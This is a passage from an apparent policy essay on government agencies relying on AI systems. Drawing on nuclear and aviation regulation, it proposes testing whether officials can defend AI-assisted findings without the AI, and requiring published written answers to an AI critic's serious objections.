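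No supplier can provide an agency with staff who have done the work before. In ONR's model, knowledge passes from the designer to the company that will run the plant. With AI, the agency's own expertise could shrink as its experienced people retire, a risk the NRC already faces. However, an intelligent customer needs to know less than someone who does the analysis, and an AI system that answers questions might help staff learn enough to meet that lower standard.

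ONR expects a company's own people to be able to lead the argument for safety. An agency could similarly test whether its officials are intelligent customers by asking them to defend important findings, without the AI system's help, against questions from an outside specialist. If officials could defend only 150 of the 200 findings where an error would cause severe harm, the agency would not be an intelligent customer for the other 50. It could send those findings to specialists or refuse to rely on them.

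The cases of the FAA's experts and the ACRS in 1956 both show that a competent objection can fail because nobody has to act on it. An AI critic has even less standing than they had, since a manager can dismiss its objections by closing the window. The agency would have to give it that standing, for example with a rule that the agency cannot approve a product until a named official has answered every serious objection in writing and published the answer.
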